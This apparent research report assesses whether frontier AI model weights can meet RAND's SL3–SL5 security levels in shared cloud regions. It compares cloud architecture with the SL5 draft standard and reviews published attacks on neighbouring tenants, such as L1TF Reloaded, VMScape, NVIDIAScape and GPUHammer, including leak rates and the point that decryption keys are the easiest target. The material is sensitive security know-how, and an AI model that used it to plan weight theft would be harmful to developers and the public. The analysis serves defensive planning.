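# Whether frontier AI model weights can be held at the highest security levels in shared commercial clouds

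## What a shared cloud is and what the security levels mean

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Its developer must guard the weights above all, because anyone with a copy of these billions of numbers, which are set during training, can run the model without the developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and several other developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the running model over the internet. Much of the hardware that runs these models belongs to cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which serve many other customers from the same buildings, networks and management software.

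For most commercial data this works well enough. Frontier weights are harder to protect because a powerful state might make stealing a single model one of its top intelligence priorities, and spend years and very large sums on it. Security engineers have not settled whether weights can be kept safe from such a state in a shared cloud or need their own physically separate cluster.

### Weights, and how long it takes to copy them

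Stealing model weights means copying a file. The developer's own copy keeps working, so the theft may go unnoticed, and the thief can pass further copies to anyone. The developer cannot switch off, correct or recall a copy on somebody else's machines. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, mentions at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and points to Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024.

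Weights are worth stealing because a model is expensive to train and cheap to run. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the structure of the network before training). The thief might infer the architecture from the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in a chip's memory, says a competitor could serve the stolen model at negligible marginal cost.

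A developer that keeps its model's weights closed can monitor how people use the model and ban those who misuse it, as Anthropic did with accounts described in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The developer loses this control over a stolen copy. A thief could remove the refusals the developer trained into the model and distribute the result at scale, a danger that *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists among the reasons for protecting weights in hardware.

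Hardware requirements somewhat limit who can use stolen weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the openly published model Kimi K3, recommends running it on linked groups of 64 or more accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. Few individuals own that much hardware, but a state with a serious cyber service can presumably get it, so the requirement does little to stop the attackers who matter most here.

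Size is the other thing that helps the defender. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, and RAND's 2024 estimate for frontier models was likewise in the terabytes. A file of that size takes time to move:

time to copy = file size / data rate

Suppose an attacker can send data out at one gigabit per second, or an eighth of a gigabyte per second. A two-terabyte file then takes about four and a half hours to send. If a device on the outgoing line limits the rate to one megabyte per second, the same file takes about 23 days, and the defenders have that long to notice.

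The formula assumes that the attacker sends the whole file through one measured exit. But an attacker can shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, raise the total rate by using a second exit, or bypass the network by having someone carry out a disk. RAND's interviewees argued heatedly about rate limits for reasons like these. Some thought the limits were incredibly useful and did little harm to legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and harmed it.

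### Five attackers and five levels

RAND's report also introduced the scale people now use to discuss weight security. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways to get at weights, and sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces their definitions in full. Each class is defined by the size of a single operation, and each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed against the class with the same number.

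| Level | Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| SL2 | OC2, professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A hacker group on a low-priority job |
| SL3 | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | A disgruntled employee |
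| SL4 | OC4, standard state operations | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | A routine operation by a foreign intelligence agency |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the handful of operations that a leading state ranks highest |

The budget rises a hundredfold between the last two rows. The most capable states can mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, whereas an OC5 operation is rare and planned around one target. The dollar figures probably make defenses look stronger than they are, because a state that already has a stock of unknown software flaws and tapped cables pays little to use them again. RAND makes this point when it warns against judging a system by what an attack on it would cost from scratch.

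A security level is a claim about what kind of attacker a system can stop. It is easy to confuse with RAND's benchmark for that level, which lists the minimum controls its experts thought necessary to meet the claim. At SL1, a cloud provider's ordinary data center is enough physical security. At SL2, the weights are kept only on servers, never on laptops, and guards admit only authorized people. SL3 adds dedicated devices for the weights and narrow software interfaces that make copying hard. SL4 adds isolated storage, hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data, and confidential computing, which prevents the machine's operator from accessing data while it is being processed. At SL5, the storage network has no connection to the outside world except where the weights are in production use. The benchmarks also require two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

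RAND says these lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A laboratory could install every control on the SL4 list and still lose its weights to an OC4 operation if it installed the controls badly or forgot a copy stored elsewhere. Another laboratory might hold off the same attacker with a different design. The definition of SL5 therefore does not by itself rule out a shared cloud, but anyone who proposes one must argue that the particular design would defeat a thousand skilled people with a billion dollars, and a list of installed controls is only part of that argument.

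In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not achievable at the time, and that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND also described SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. It wrote that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The experts agreed closely about the two lowest levels and split over the highest. A few thought the measures listed for SL3 were enough against every attacker, and a few thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what a standard for SL5 might require.

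### What a cloud region contains

Cloud computing is computing sold by usage. The customer specifies a task, or workload, and the provider decides which machines run it. *Cloudbusting* (Brackett, 2025), a policy brief for the Atlantic Council, explains that providers cut costs and improve reliability by designing and running everything centrally and by spreading many customers' workloads over the same equipment. The largest providers, called hyperscalers, group their data centers into regions and offer and manage each region as one location.

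The accelerator is at the lowest level of a region and is usually a graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia or, at Google, the company's own TPU. It has its own fast memory, which must hold the weights while the model answers. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so the operator splits it across many. Several accelerators sit in a host, a server that also has ordinary processors and memory. On many hosts, a program called the hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines, each of which looks to its user like a separate computer. The hypervisor keeps one customer's virtual machine from reading another's memory.

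Cables and switches connect the hosts to one another, to storage and to outside networks. Frontier models need especially fast links between accelerators, and the provider may put these on a separate network from ordinary traffic. Storage is another set of servers, which hold the weight file when no machine is running the model. Each time an operator starts a new copy of the model, the file crosses the network from storage to the hosts.

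The provider manages all of this through the control plane, its own systems for creating, configuring, updating and authorizing what customers run. When a customer requests a machine, the control plane picks a host, installs software on it, connects the storage and grants permissions. Security reviewers are especially interested in the control plane because whoever commands it may be able to grant access to the weight file without breaking the isolation between customers.

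A shared cloud also includes the building, with its power, cooling, locks and guards. The provider may own the building or lease space in a colocation building, where several companies keep their own equipment. The cloud's staff include technicians who replace broken parts, engineers who write and send out updates, and support workers who investigate customers' technical problems. Some of them never enter the building but have credentials that give them remote access to the systems inside.

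### Five arrangements, and who uses them

"In the cloud" can therefore mean quite different things. From least to most separate, a developer could keep its weights in any of these arrangements:

1. A shared host. Other customers' virtual machines run on the same server, and the hypervisor is the main barrier between them.
2. A dedicated host. The developer has the whole server to itself, though the network, storage, control plane and building still serve everybody.
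3. A dedicated cluster in a shared region. The developer has a large block of servers, often with its own fast links between accelerators. The provider manages the block through the same control plane as the rest of the region.
4. An isolated cluster run by a provider. The cluster has its own fence, network and management systems, and the provider's staff still operate it.
5. An air-gapped site. No network connects it to the outside, and people carry data in and out under supervision.

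An air-gapped site cannot serve customers over the internet, so a developer that sells online access to its model will need to keep at least one copy somewhere that is not air-gapped.

Public information about which developers use which clouds comes mostly from commercial announcements, which reveal more about the partners than about how customers' systems are kept separate. As of December 2025, according to Brackett, Anthropic trained its models and served customers on Amazon's managed container service, and Amazon offered Anthropic's models to its own cloud customers through Bedrock. Microsoft's Azure cloud ran OpenAI's models. Oracle had hired Crusoe to build more capacity for OpenAI under the Stargate project, and Google had agreed to supply OpenAI with additional capacity through CoreWeave, a smaller provider. Google is both a model developer and a cloud provider, but it also rents its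 TPU platform to outside customers such as Cohere.

Two well-known examples are Stargate's first campus in Abilene, Texas, and Project Rainier, a large cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic near New Carlisle, Indiana. A campus for one customer may be physically close to an isolated cluster, but the provider can still run it from its ordinary control plane. In that case, it is a dedicated cluster in a shared region with unusually few other customers. Amazon's container service suggests this arrangement because it is "managed", meaning that Amazon operates the software that starts and places the customer's jobs. My best reading would be wrong if the provider keeps a separate set of management systems for its AI customer. That is possible, and an announcement probably wouldn't mention it.

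The number of copies of the weights also grows as a model is used. Training happens in a few places, but *CloakLM* describes models being served to customers from rented accelerators, shared data centers and distant locations, with the same weight file in use through millions of requests. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes running models in separate, purpose-built SL5 facilities instead.

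### Where laboratory security stands

Laboratories do not publish their security level, so outsiders have to estimate it. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk on May 30, that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4 and that some laboratories were much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people, so she has closer contact with these companies than most observers. She said the figures were her own estimate and that nobody had stated them publicly.

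*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a more recent essay written after a security breach at Anthropic in April 2026, rates frontier companies a little higher, as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It credits Anthropic with one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its systems, but it does so in the network, while RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for a hardware limit. If both estimates are about right, the leading laboratories gained perhaps one level in a year and are still two levels below the one meant to withstand a top-priority state operation. Neither estimate is based on a published inspection, so I would not rely on the difference between them.

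The breach shows how access controls can fail without anyone stealing the weights. An unauthorized group reportedly reached Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners, through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. The group used the model, but the essay does not report that anyone copied it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, apparently not counting the earlier leaks at Meta and Mistral. This is mildly reassuring about criminals, who tend to sell or publish what they steal. It is much weaker evidence about states, which have every reason to keep a theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

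## Setting the target for a hosting site

Before a developer can require SL5 in a hosting contract, someone has to turn the level into yes-or-no questions that an inspector could answer at a particular building. For example, "dedicated devices" could be checked by asking whether any other customer's job can ever start on the same machine, and "isolated storage" by asking whether any route, direct or indirect, exists from the weight file to a device outside.

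A hosting site's security target depends on what the site will do with its copy of the weights. RAND's 2024 report distinguishes five settings: training, research on a trained model, the developer's own internal use, service to customers over the internet, and installation at another organization. A site that is secure enough for training may not be secure enough for serving customers, which requires an internet connection.

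### SL3 leaves room for a shared region

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on August 25, 2026, sets the newest target for SL3. It proposes 262 controls against organized cybercrime and insiders, which RAND adapted from Special Publication 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) catalog of security controls. The controls address 31 methods of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. That number fits RAND's 2024 assessment, which rated eight of 38 methods as probably out of reach for everyone below OC4.

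RAND designed the controls so that a laboratory could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. Planning and building a large data center takes longer than that, so RAND presumably assumed that laboratories could reach SL3 in the buildings they already use, many of which belong to cloud companies. The 2024 benchmark supports this reading, since RAND included a "secure cloud network (if applicable)" among its SL3 measures for storing weights.

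A shared region still has to change to meet the SL3 benchmark. The benchmark calls for devices that handle only the weights and their security data, which rules out a shared host but not a dedicated one. It also calls for frequent searches of the premises for intruders and routine searches for unauthorized devices. A developer cannot search a hyperscaler's data centers itself, so the contract would have to require the provider to do the searches and share the records.

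The supply chain requirement may be the most demanding of these. RAND wants suppliers' security to be commensurate with the developer's own, and a cloud provider that runs the machines is among a developer's most important suppliers. On a plain reading, the provider must also reach SL3, which includes protecting against its own disgruntled employees.

### What the SL4 and SL5 benchmarks add

At SL4, RAND advises against relying on software or general-purpose hardware at the points that matter most for security. An ordinary cloud region relies on software at those points, in the hypervisor and the control plane. RAND calls for specialized hardware on every external interface to the weights and accepts that this may change how companies set up data centers. It also calls for protection against eavesdropping, a ban on personal and other stray devices near the equipment, and a meticulous log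 of everyone who enters. None of this requires a separate building, and a provider could probably do most of it in a dedicated, locked hall.

The SL5 benchmark is harder to reconcile with how clouds work, and not only because of its isolated storage network:

- Nobody enters without supervision.
- Software and hardware come only from the developer itself or from an extremely reliable source.
- No recovery system exists for lost encryption keys.
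- Security takes priority over keeping the service running. If a critical fault occurs on the isolated network, technicians may not connect an outside device to diagnose it.

A cloud company sells uptime, and it writes its own management software and updates it for all customers at once. The company could count as an "extremely reliable source", but the AI developer would have to establish that for every update.

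RAND also wants protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret information in restricted compartments.

### The Task Force's draft

Thiergart and colleagues turn SL5 into something closer to a building specification. Version 0.1 of their standard came out in March 2026, and a June update kept the same version number. Its 43 controls are written as additions to NIST's catalog and cover only what a developer must plan years ahead, such as construction and hardware purchases. A site that meets all 43 therefore meets only part of the eventual standard.

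The attacker in the draft is RAND's OC5, a state operation with a budget of $1 billion. Spread over 1,000 people and three years, that is roughly $330,000 per person per year, in addition to the state's existing infrastructure and access. An attacker of this size could also get someone hired by the provider, tamper with a delivery of servers, or rent the space next door.

The draft's main use case is a laboratory close to fully automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect a model at that stage to be worth more for internal research than for sale to customers. The draft also covers more than RAND's 2024 report does, including research code and the model's input and output data, and it addresses sabotage as well as theft. Someone concerned only about stolen weights could therefore drop some of the requirements. The draft allows for this in its construction rules, which depend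 on whether the developer is worried only about the theft of weights and keys.

No part of the SL5 Network may connect to an outside network. It may join several data centers and even an office in San Francisco, provided that every site meets the full standard. Traffic between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The "air gap" therefore separates the developer's network from everyone else's, and the draft does not specify who must own the fiber between two sites. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such long links can withstand an attack by a state.

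Within this network, **Weight Enclaves** hold the weights and every system that reads them directly to train the model, run it or study its internals. Each enclave stays in one facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave. A cap limits how much data can leave over the network, and anything larger travels on encrypted disks. Only tested and signed code runs inside, so engineers cannot experiment interactively there.

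The one-facility rule prevents a developer from spreading a single enclave across a region's data centers. But the draft seems to allow several buildings on one site, because it requires hardened, alarmed conduit for enclave traffic that leaves a protected area, explicitly including traffic between buildings.

**Red and Black Zones.** All SL5 Network equipment is in Red Zones, which follow US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold secret material. The walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell, normally without windows. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorized person. Black Zones have no network path to the protected information.

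**Emanations.** A skilled eavesdropper can learn what a machine is processing from the radio signals its chips and cables give off and from the fluctuations they cause on the power line. Governments use the name TEMPEST for both the study of this problem and the defenses against it. The draft requires radio shielding around each Red Zone and dedicated equipment to smooth its power supply. The racks that process the weights need their own shielding, which must reduce signal power by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

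Two people with the highest of five internal clearances must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Anyone else, including a vendor's repair technician, needs a cleared escort throughout the visit, and the escort's employer must log everything the visitor does.

### How an ordinary region scores

The table compares these requirements with how providers generally run a shared region. The first three rows come from RAND's benchmarks and the rest from the draft. "Achievable by contract" means that a provider could meet the requirement for one customer while still running a shared region for the others. The verdicts are inferences from how clouds work, and a provider with unusual practices might do better or worse. The table omits the draft's requirements for the accelerators because those depend on the chip maker.

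| Requirement | Ordinary shared region | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded building, entry only for authorized people (SL2) | Met | RAND accepts standard cloud data centers for this |
| Machines that handle only the weights and their security data (SL3) | Achievable by contract | Providers can reserve whole servers for one customer |
| Hardware protection at critical points (SL4) | Achievable by contract | The provider must rebuild the boundary of the developer's cluster |
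| No connection to outside networks | Incompatible | The control plane, storage and customer traffic all use such connections |
| Each Weight Enclave in one facility | Achievable by contract | The provider can reserve machines in one place |
| Outbound cap in hardware | Achievable by contract | It needs a special device at every exit |
| Only tested and signed code in the enclave | Achievable by contract, with difficulty | The provider must submit its own software and updates for approval |
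| Closed Red Zone with interlocking doors | Achievable by contract | The provider can build a room within a larger hall |
| Shielded rooms and racks, separate power conditioning | Achievable by contract | It requires construction well in advance |
| Two cleared people present, escorts for others | Achievable by contract | The provider can no longer send whichever technician is free |
| Hardened conduit for enclave traffic outside the Red Zone | Achievable by contract | The provider must lay and monitor it |
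| Paired encryption devices between facilities | Achievable by contract | The developer can install them at both ends |

Only one row is incompatible, but that fails the site, because meeting the other requirements does not make up for missing one. It also changes how the cluster must be run, because without an outside connection the cluster cannot receive commands from the region's control plane, fetch files from its shared storage or get its automatic updates. The provider would have to install separate management systems inside the Red Zone. The developer would then be renting a room, electricity, cooling and perhaps trained staff, which is an isolated cluster in the first section's terms.

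The rows marked "achievable" also leave out a timing problem. The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A provider cannot add a shielded shell around a working hall that quickly, so the developer would have to order a shielded room long before knowing whether it will need one.

### A separate network does not mean a separate campus

The draft does not require SL5 weights to be held on a fenced campus that the developer owns. Thiergart and colleagues allow Black Zones in the same facility as Red Zones, as long as no network joins them. Other customers' servers could stand in a Black Zone. Their list of open questions includes whether a Weight Enclave needs separation at the level of the rack, the room or the building, so they are unlikely to have already decided on a campus.

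The draft also does not require the developer to own the building. The Task Force's technical group includes people from colocation companies. The draft's baseline is Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department standard. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online companion to the SL5 standard, describes Impact Level 6 as the standard for cloud providers that handle Secret information. A cloud company could therefore operate an SL5 site.

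But sharing a building with other customers does add risk. The draft recommends layers of protection around the Red Zone, such as a perimeter fence, controls at the building's entrance and guarded areas inside. Those layers protect less if a spy can get through them by becoming a customer. The spy could then keep an antenna on the other side of a wall from the weights for months, with a plausible reason to have electronics there. Shielding is supposed to keep the antenna from picking up signals, but its effectiveness will depend on its quality and upkeep.

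Thiergart and colleagues list the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression as another open question. An attacker is unlikely to steal terabytes of data through a shared cooling system, but a neighbor who could interfere with it might shut the cluster down, and the draft's goals include protecting availability. A room in a shared building looks defensible for a developer worried only about theft, but the case for a separate building is stronger if the developer also fears sabotage, though the draft does not settle the question.

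### Does the cloud fail only because of the air gap?

A cloud provider might object that the test is rigged, because the draft prohibits outside connections and shared regions have them. On this view, shared regions fail by definition, and the result is not evidence of whether anyone could actually steal the weights.

The objection is partly right. Without the single prohibition, nothing in the table would be strictly incompatible with a shared region. RAND's 2024 benchmark also requires an isolated network, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because RAND and the Task Force may be repeating the same body of expert opinion. At least three people, Vijay Bolina, Jason Clinton and Phil Venables, appear in the acknowledgments of both documents, and the Task Force took its terms from RAND.

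The prohibition does remove a risk, however. Every outside connection ends at a device that must read what strangers send it, and the device's software may have flaws its maker does not know about. RAND gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used program for encrypting internet connections, in which 21 high-severity flaws were reported in nine years. Capable attackers often find such flaws years before anyone reports them, so RAND assumes that a strong state holds several unreported flaws at any time. If that is right, a defender who keeps a connection is relying on the state having no working flaw for that particular device, or on something behind the device stopping the intruder.

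Attackers can still get into air-gapped networks. RAND includes this in its list of attacks, and cites the Iranian nuclear program among organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. People carry disks and replacement parts across the gap, which is largely why the draft has rules on escorts, signed code and component inspection.

An analysis that does not start from an air gap also supports separation. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examined training sites with one owner and one tenant, so other tenants were not a factor. It still found that the systems for managing machines and their built-in software can turn one break-in into the loss of a whole cluster. It recommends isolating the management network and treating it as the most sensitive part of the site. An ordinary cloud region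 does nearly the opposite, since one control plane reaches many customers' machines.

The objection succeeds against a careless version of the argument that rests entirely on the term "air gap". Even without an air-gap requirement, the provider of a shared region would still have to separate the management systems, submit its updates for approval, cap outgoing data and restrict its own technicians. The only remaining links to the rest of the region would then be some shared network equipment and a guarded connection. It is reasonable to debate whether those links are tolerable at SL5, and RAND's exception for production use means that anyone who serves customers with an SL5 model will have to.

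### The outcome or the checklist

This reflects a disagreement about what SL5 is. RAND defines it by its outcome, and the draft's requirements are only one way to achieve that outcome. A design that stops the same attacker is therefore SL5 under RAND's definition, with or without an air gap.

The required outcome differs between documents. RAND's is to plausibly thwart "most" top-priority operations, while Thiergart and colleagues leave out the "most". The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, sets an unqualified goal on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that of security "capable of withstanding" the most capable states. A developer should choose one wording before debating designs, and RAND's is the only one that a realistic site has much hope of meeting.

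The argument for a checklist is that a company cannot directly test whether its site would withstand a state attack, because it cannot hire a thousand state hackers to try for three years. An inspector can, however, check for specific faults, such as a cable that should not be there. RAND adds that when every organization sets its own requirements, companies can reach wildly different ideas of what is secure, which matters more when the public would share the damage.

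Checklists can also fail, because people may work to satisfy the list and miss whatever is not on it. The draft also lacks some of the numbers a strict checklist would need, such as a figure for the outbound cap. It lets the company's own security chief certify the site, a choice that Thiergart and colleagues themselves question. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take a middle position in their framework for protecting AI research secrets. They describe the protection that a given secret probably needs against a given attacker, and leave each organization to decide which secrets deserve it.

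It seems best to treat the draft as the default and let a provider depart from it on evidence. Thiergart and colleagues allow for this by saying that new evidence may change their requirements. The provider should have to justify the departure, because a missing connection needs much less defending than one that somebody promises to guard. But the burden of proof should not be impossible to meet, since the draft itself has no record of stopping an OC5 operation, and some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could.

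For a shared cloud, the evidence would have to begin with a complete map of all copies of the weights, including backups and checkpoints, the snapshots that a developer saves during training so that it can resume after a fault. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint is a portable copy of the model and that existing standards do not protect it sufficiently. The provider's usual security certificates would therefore be weak evidence. The foundation reviewed several of the common standards behind them, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, and found that they were not designed for AI training.

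Next, the provider would have to show what happens if its own systems are compromised. Suppose an attacker has fully taken over the control plane and has every administrator's password. If the attacker can then remove the weights before the defenders can react, the design fails, however unlikely the provider thinks such a compromise is. The same exercise tests whether the protective layers are independent, as RAND's benchmark of eight layers requires. If one control plane manages the encryption keys, the access rules and the logs, an attacker who takes it over defeats all three, so they should count as one layer.

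Outside testers would have to try to extract the weights from the real system. RAND already calls for an elite external team with access to designs and code at SL3, and for repeated attempts to extract the weights at SL4. For SL5, the provider could give the testers an exploitable flaw in each layer in turn, since a state may well have one. The testers should also be free to test staff and physical security, because strong software does not stop a bribed technician. They would have to retest after major changes, because a cloud that updates every week soon differs from the system they tested.

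Even a clean test result would show only that these particular testers failed. No commercial team can imitate the methods of OC5 attackers, which are years ahead of public knowledge. An alternative design therefore needs an argument that holds when the attacker's method is unknown. For example, the argument could be that a physical limit on outgoing data makes the theft too slow whatever software the attacker controls. An argument that depends on the provider's staff noticing the intruder in time does not meet this requirement.

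## Checking the separation between neighboring customers

A spy can open a cloud account as easily as anyone else, so a provider has to assume that some of its customers are hostile. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) lists what a hostile customer might do to an AI developer that uses the same equipment. It is NIST's draft Special Publication 800-239, released for public comment in July 2026. The draft names threats and possible remedies but gives no leak rates or success rates, so a reviewer can use it to decide what to check but needs other sources for measurements.

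Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in shared AI data centers. Users want their data kept private, the model's owner wants its weights kept safe, and the operator has to protect the site from malicious code that any tenant might run. Neither the developer nor the provider can confirm that neighboring customers are trustworthy, so the separation has to work even when a neighbor is an attacker.

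### What stands between two tenants

On a processor, the hypervisor gives each virtual machine its own map of memory. When a program inside the virtual machine uses a memory address, the processor translates it twice, first with a table that the customer controls and then with one that only the hypervisor can change. The second table has no entries for other customers' memory, so any attempt to reach that memory fails.

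Many AI services use containers alongside or instead of virtual machines. A container has its own files and its own view of the system, but it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. One flaw in that kernel can expose every container on the machine.

Accelerators have weaker boundaries between customers in some services. A provider can divide one accelerator among customers or let them take turns on it. Guo and Tomlinson warn that its memory may still hold one customer's data when the next customer's job starts, unless something clears it first. A model developer's leftover data could include gigabytes of weights.

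The provider's software and switches track which customer's traffic is which and drop any that would cross from one customer to another. The fast links between accelerators often use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving that machine's processor. This speeds up training, but it relies on the network hardware to enforce permissions correctly.

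Storage has the least physical separation of the four. Thousands of customers keep files in the same service, and a permission check should stop a stranger from getting the weight file. If the developer has encrypted the file, the stranger would also need the key to read it.

Separation can fail through an escape or a side channel. In an escape, the attacker's code gets out of its virtual machine or container and runs on the host, where it can reach whatever the host can reach. In a side-channel attack, the code stays inside its virtual machine or container and infers secrets from hardware it shares with the victim, for example by timing memory reads. Escapes can expose a whole machine at once, while side channels usually leak slowly and may leave nothing in the logs.

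### Leaks through the processor

The most realistic recent test of a side channel took place in Google's and Amazon's production clouds. It relied on the way modern processors carry out some instructions before determining whether they are needed, then undo the unneeded ones. The undone instructions leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory beside each processor core.

In 2018, researchers discovered a flaw in some Intel processors, L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), that let a virtual machine read someone else's data from this cache. Providers responded by emptying the cache before a customer's virtual machine resumed, and by never running two customers on one core at the same time. However, the hypervisor still shared cores with customers. *Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, describes an attack called L1TF Reloaded, which combines L1TF with a second flaw. The second flaw is harmless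 on its own, but it makes the hypervisor load other customers' memory into the cache, where L1TF can read it.

The team rented virtual machines through ordinary customer accounts and had no inside information about either cloud. Both companies had given permission, and the team used reserved hosts so that only its own machines were at risk. On Google's N1 machines, the attack stole a web server's private key in 25 of 28 attempts, taking 14.2 hours on average. It also succeeded in all ten attempts on a host that the team had loaded heavily with other work. The attack leaked about one byte per second, and neither company's monitoring detected it over several months.

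On Amazon's C5 machines, the same attack read some of the host's data but none of the victim's, because Amazon had already removed customers' memory from the hypervisor's address space. Google later deployed a comparable protection and paid the team more than $150,000. Both companies also patched the second flaw.

The vulnerable processors are old, and the servers that hold frontier accelerators probably have newer ones. Still, the result shows that a provider's list of patches does not prove its customers are isolated from each other. Google had patched L1TF years earlier and was still exposed. Amazon's customers were safe because of a general protection that did not depend on anyone knowing about this attack.

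VMScape, an attack that a group at ETH Zurich published in 2025, affects newer chips. It lets a virtual machine influence how the processor predicts the next instruction while running the host's own software. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* said it affected all of AMD's Zen processors and older Intel ones, but the Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page also lists Intel's Alder Lake generation and later. According to the security company Kaspersky, the attack leaked 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor, with almost perfect reliability. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* says recovering a cryptographic key takes about 18 minutes. The fix clears the processor's stored predictions and typically reduces performance by about 1%.

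VMScape leaked memory from QEMU, a program on the host that provides virtual disks and network cards, rather than directly from a neighbor's virtual machine. An attacker would have to find something useful in that memory, such as a disk encryption key, and then use it against the neighbor.

### What a slow leak can steal

These rates are tiny compared with the size of a frontier model. Suppose a side channel leaks 10 bytes per second, which falls between the two measured rates:

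one terabyte: 1,000,000,000,000 bytes / 10 bytes per second = 100 billion seconds, or about 3,170 years

one 32-byte key: 32 bytes / 10 bytes per second = 3.2 seconds

Even at VMScape's faster rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 990 years. The attacker could run leaks in parallel, but would need thousands, each next to a host that holds a different part of the model. Also, a running model keeps its weights mainly in the accelerators' memory, but both attacks read the host's memory.

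A slow leak therefore threatens keys first. An attacker with the right key or password may be able to copy the weight file from storage at network speed and decrypt it. A decryption key is useless without the encrypted file, but an attacker who already has the file, for example from a stolen backup, needs only the 32-byte key.

An attacker would need longer than three seconds. In the Google tests, Hertogh and colleagues spent almost 11 of the 14 hours finding a starting point in the host's memory. Reading the 256-byte key took just under half an hour because they misread many bytes and had to read them again. A 32-byte key would take three or four minutes at that pace.

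Replacing keys every few hours, before a 14-hour attack can finish, probably protects a developer less than it seems to. Most of the 14 hours were spent learning the layout of the host, and an attacker who has done that once might only need to repeat the last steps, which took well under an hour.

### A container escape and a fault in accelerator memory

An escape does not have this speed problem. In July 2025, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, the software that allows containers to use Nvidia's GPUs. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that an attacker needed only to run their own container on a service that used the toolkit to take full control of the host. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. It affected versions up to 1.17.7, and Nvidia fixed it in 1.17.8, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902 · Nvidia+4 · Nvidia Container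 Toolkit+4* (2025).

Whoever controls the host can read the weights as the host loads them, and can send them out as fast as the network allows. A cap on outbound traffic might then be the only thing that slows the theft. If the provider runs each customer's containers inside a separate virtual machine, the attacker still has to defeat the hypervisor. Changing providers would not have helped, though. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* uses this flaw as an example of how one popular piece of software can expose customers of every cloud that runs it.

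Accelerator memory can also fail in a way that damages a model without revealing its weights. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that electrical disturbance changes bits in neighboring rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate this on a GPU. The attacker took turns with the victim on the same GPU and used no special privileges. Changing bits in the victim's model reduced its accuracy from 80% to less than 1%.

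The attack copied no weights, so it matters more to a developer that fears sabotage than to one that fears only theft. The evidence is also narrow. *GDDRHammer*, a later paper by Hu, Brown and colleagues on the same kind of attack, points out that the Toronto team tested one GPU and saw just eight changed bits. That GPU was an Nvidia A6000 with GDDR6 memory, while the accelerators in large AI clusters generally use high-bandwidth memory, which is built differently. According to The Hacker News (2025), Nvidia responded that the risk depends on the memory device, the platform and its settings. The usual defense is error-correcting memory, which can repair a single changed bit.

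### Renting the whole machine

Frontier developers can reasonably reply that they do not share chips. A frontier model fills every accelerator it runs on, so its developer rents whole servers, often thousands at a time. An attacker with an ordinary account cannot run code on those servers, and so cannot use L1TF Reloaded, VMScape or GPUHammer against them. A site that meets RAND's SL3 benchmark should already have removed other customers from these servers.

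The table shows how far the reply goes. The answers are inferences from how each attack works.

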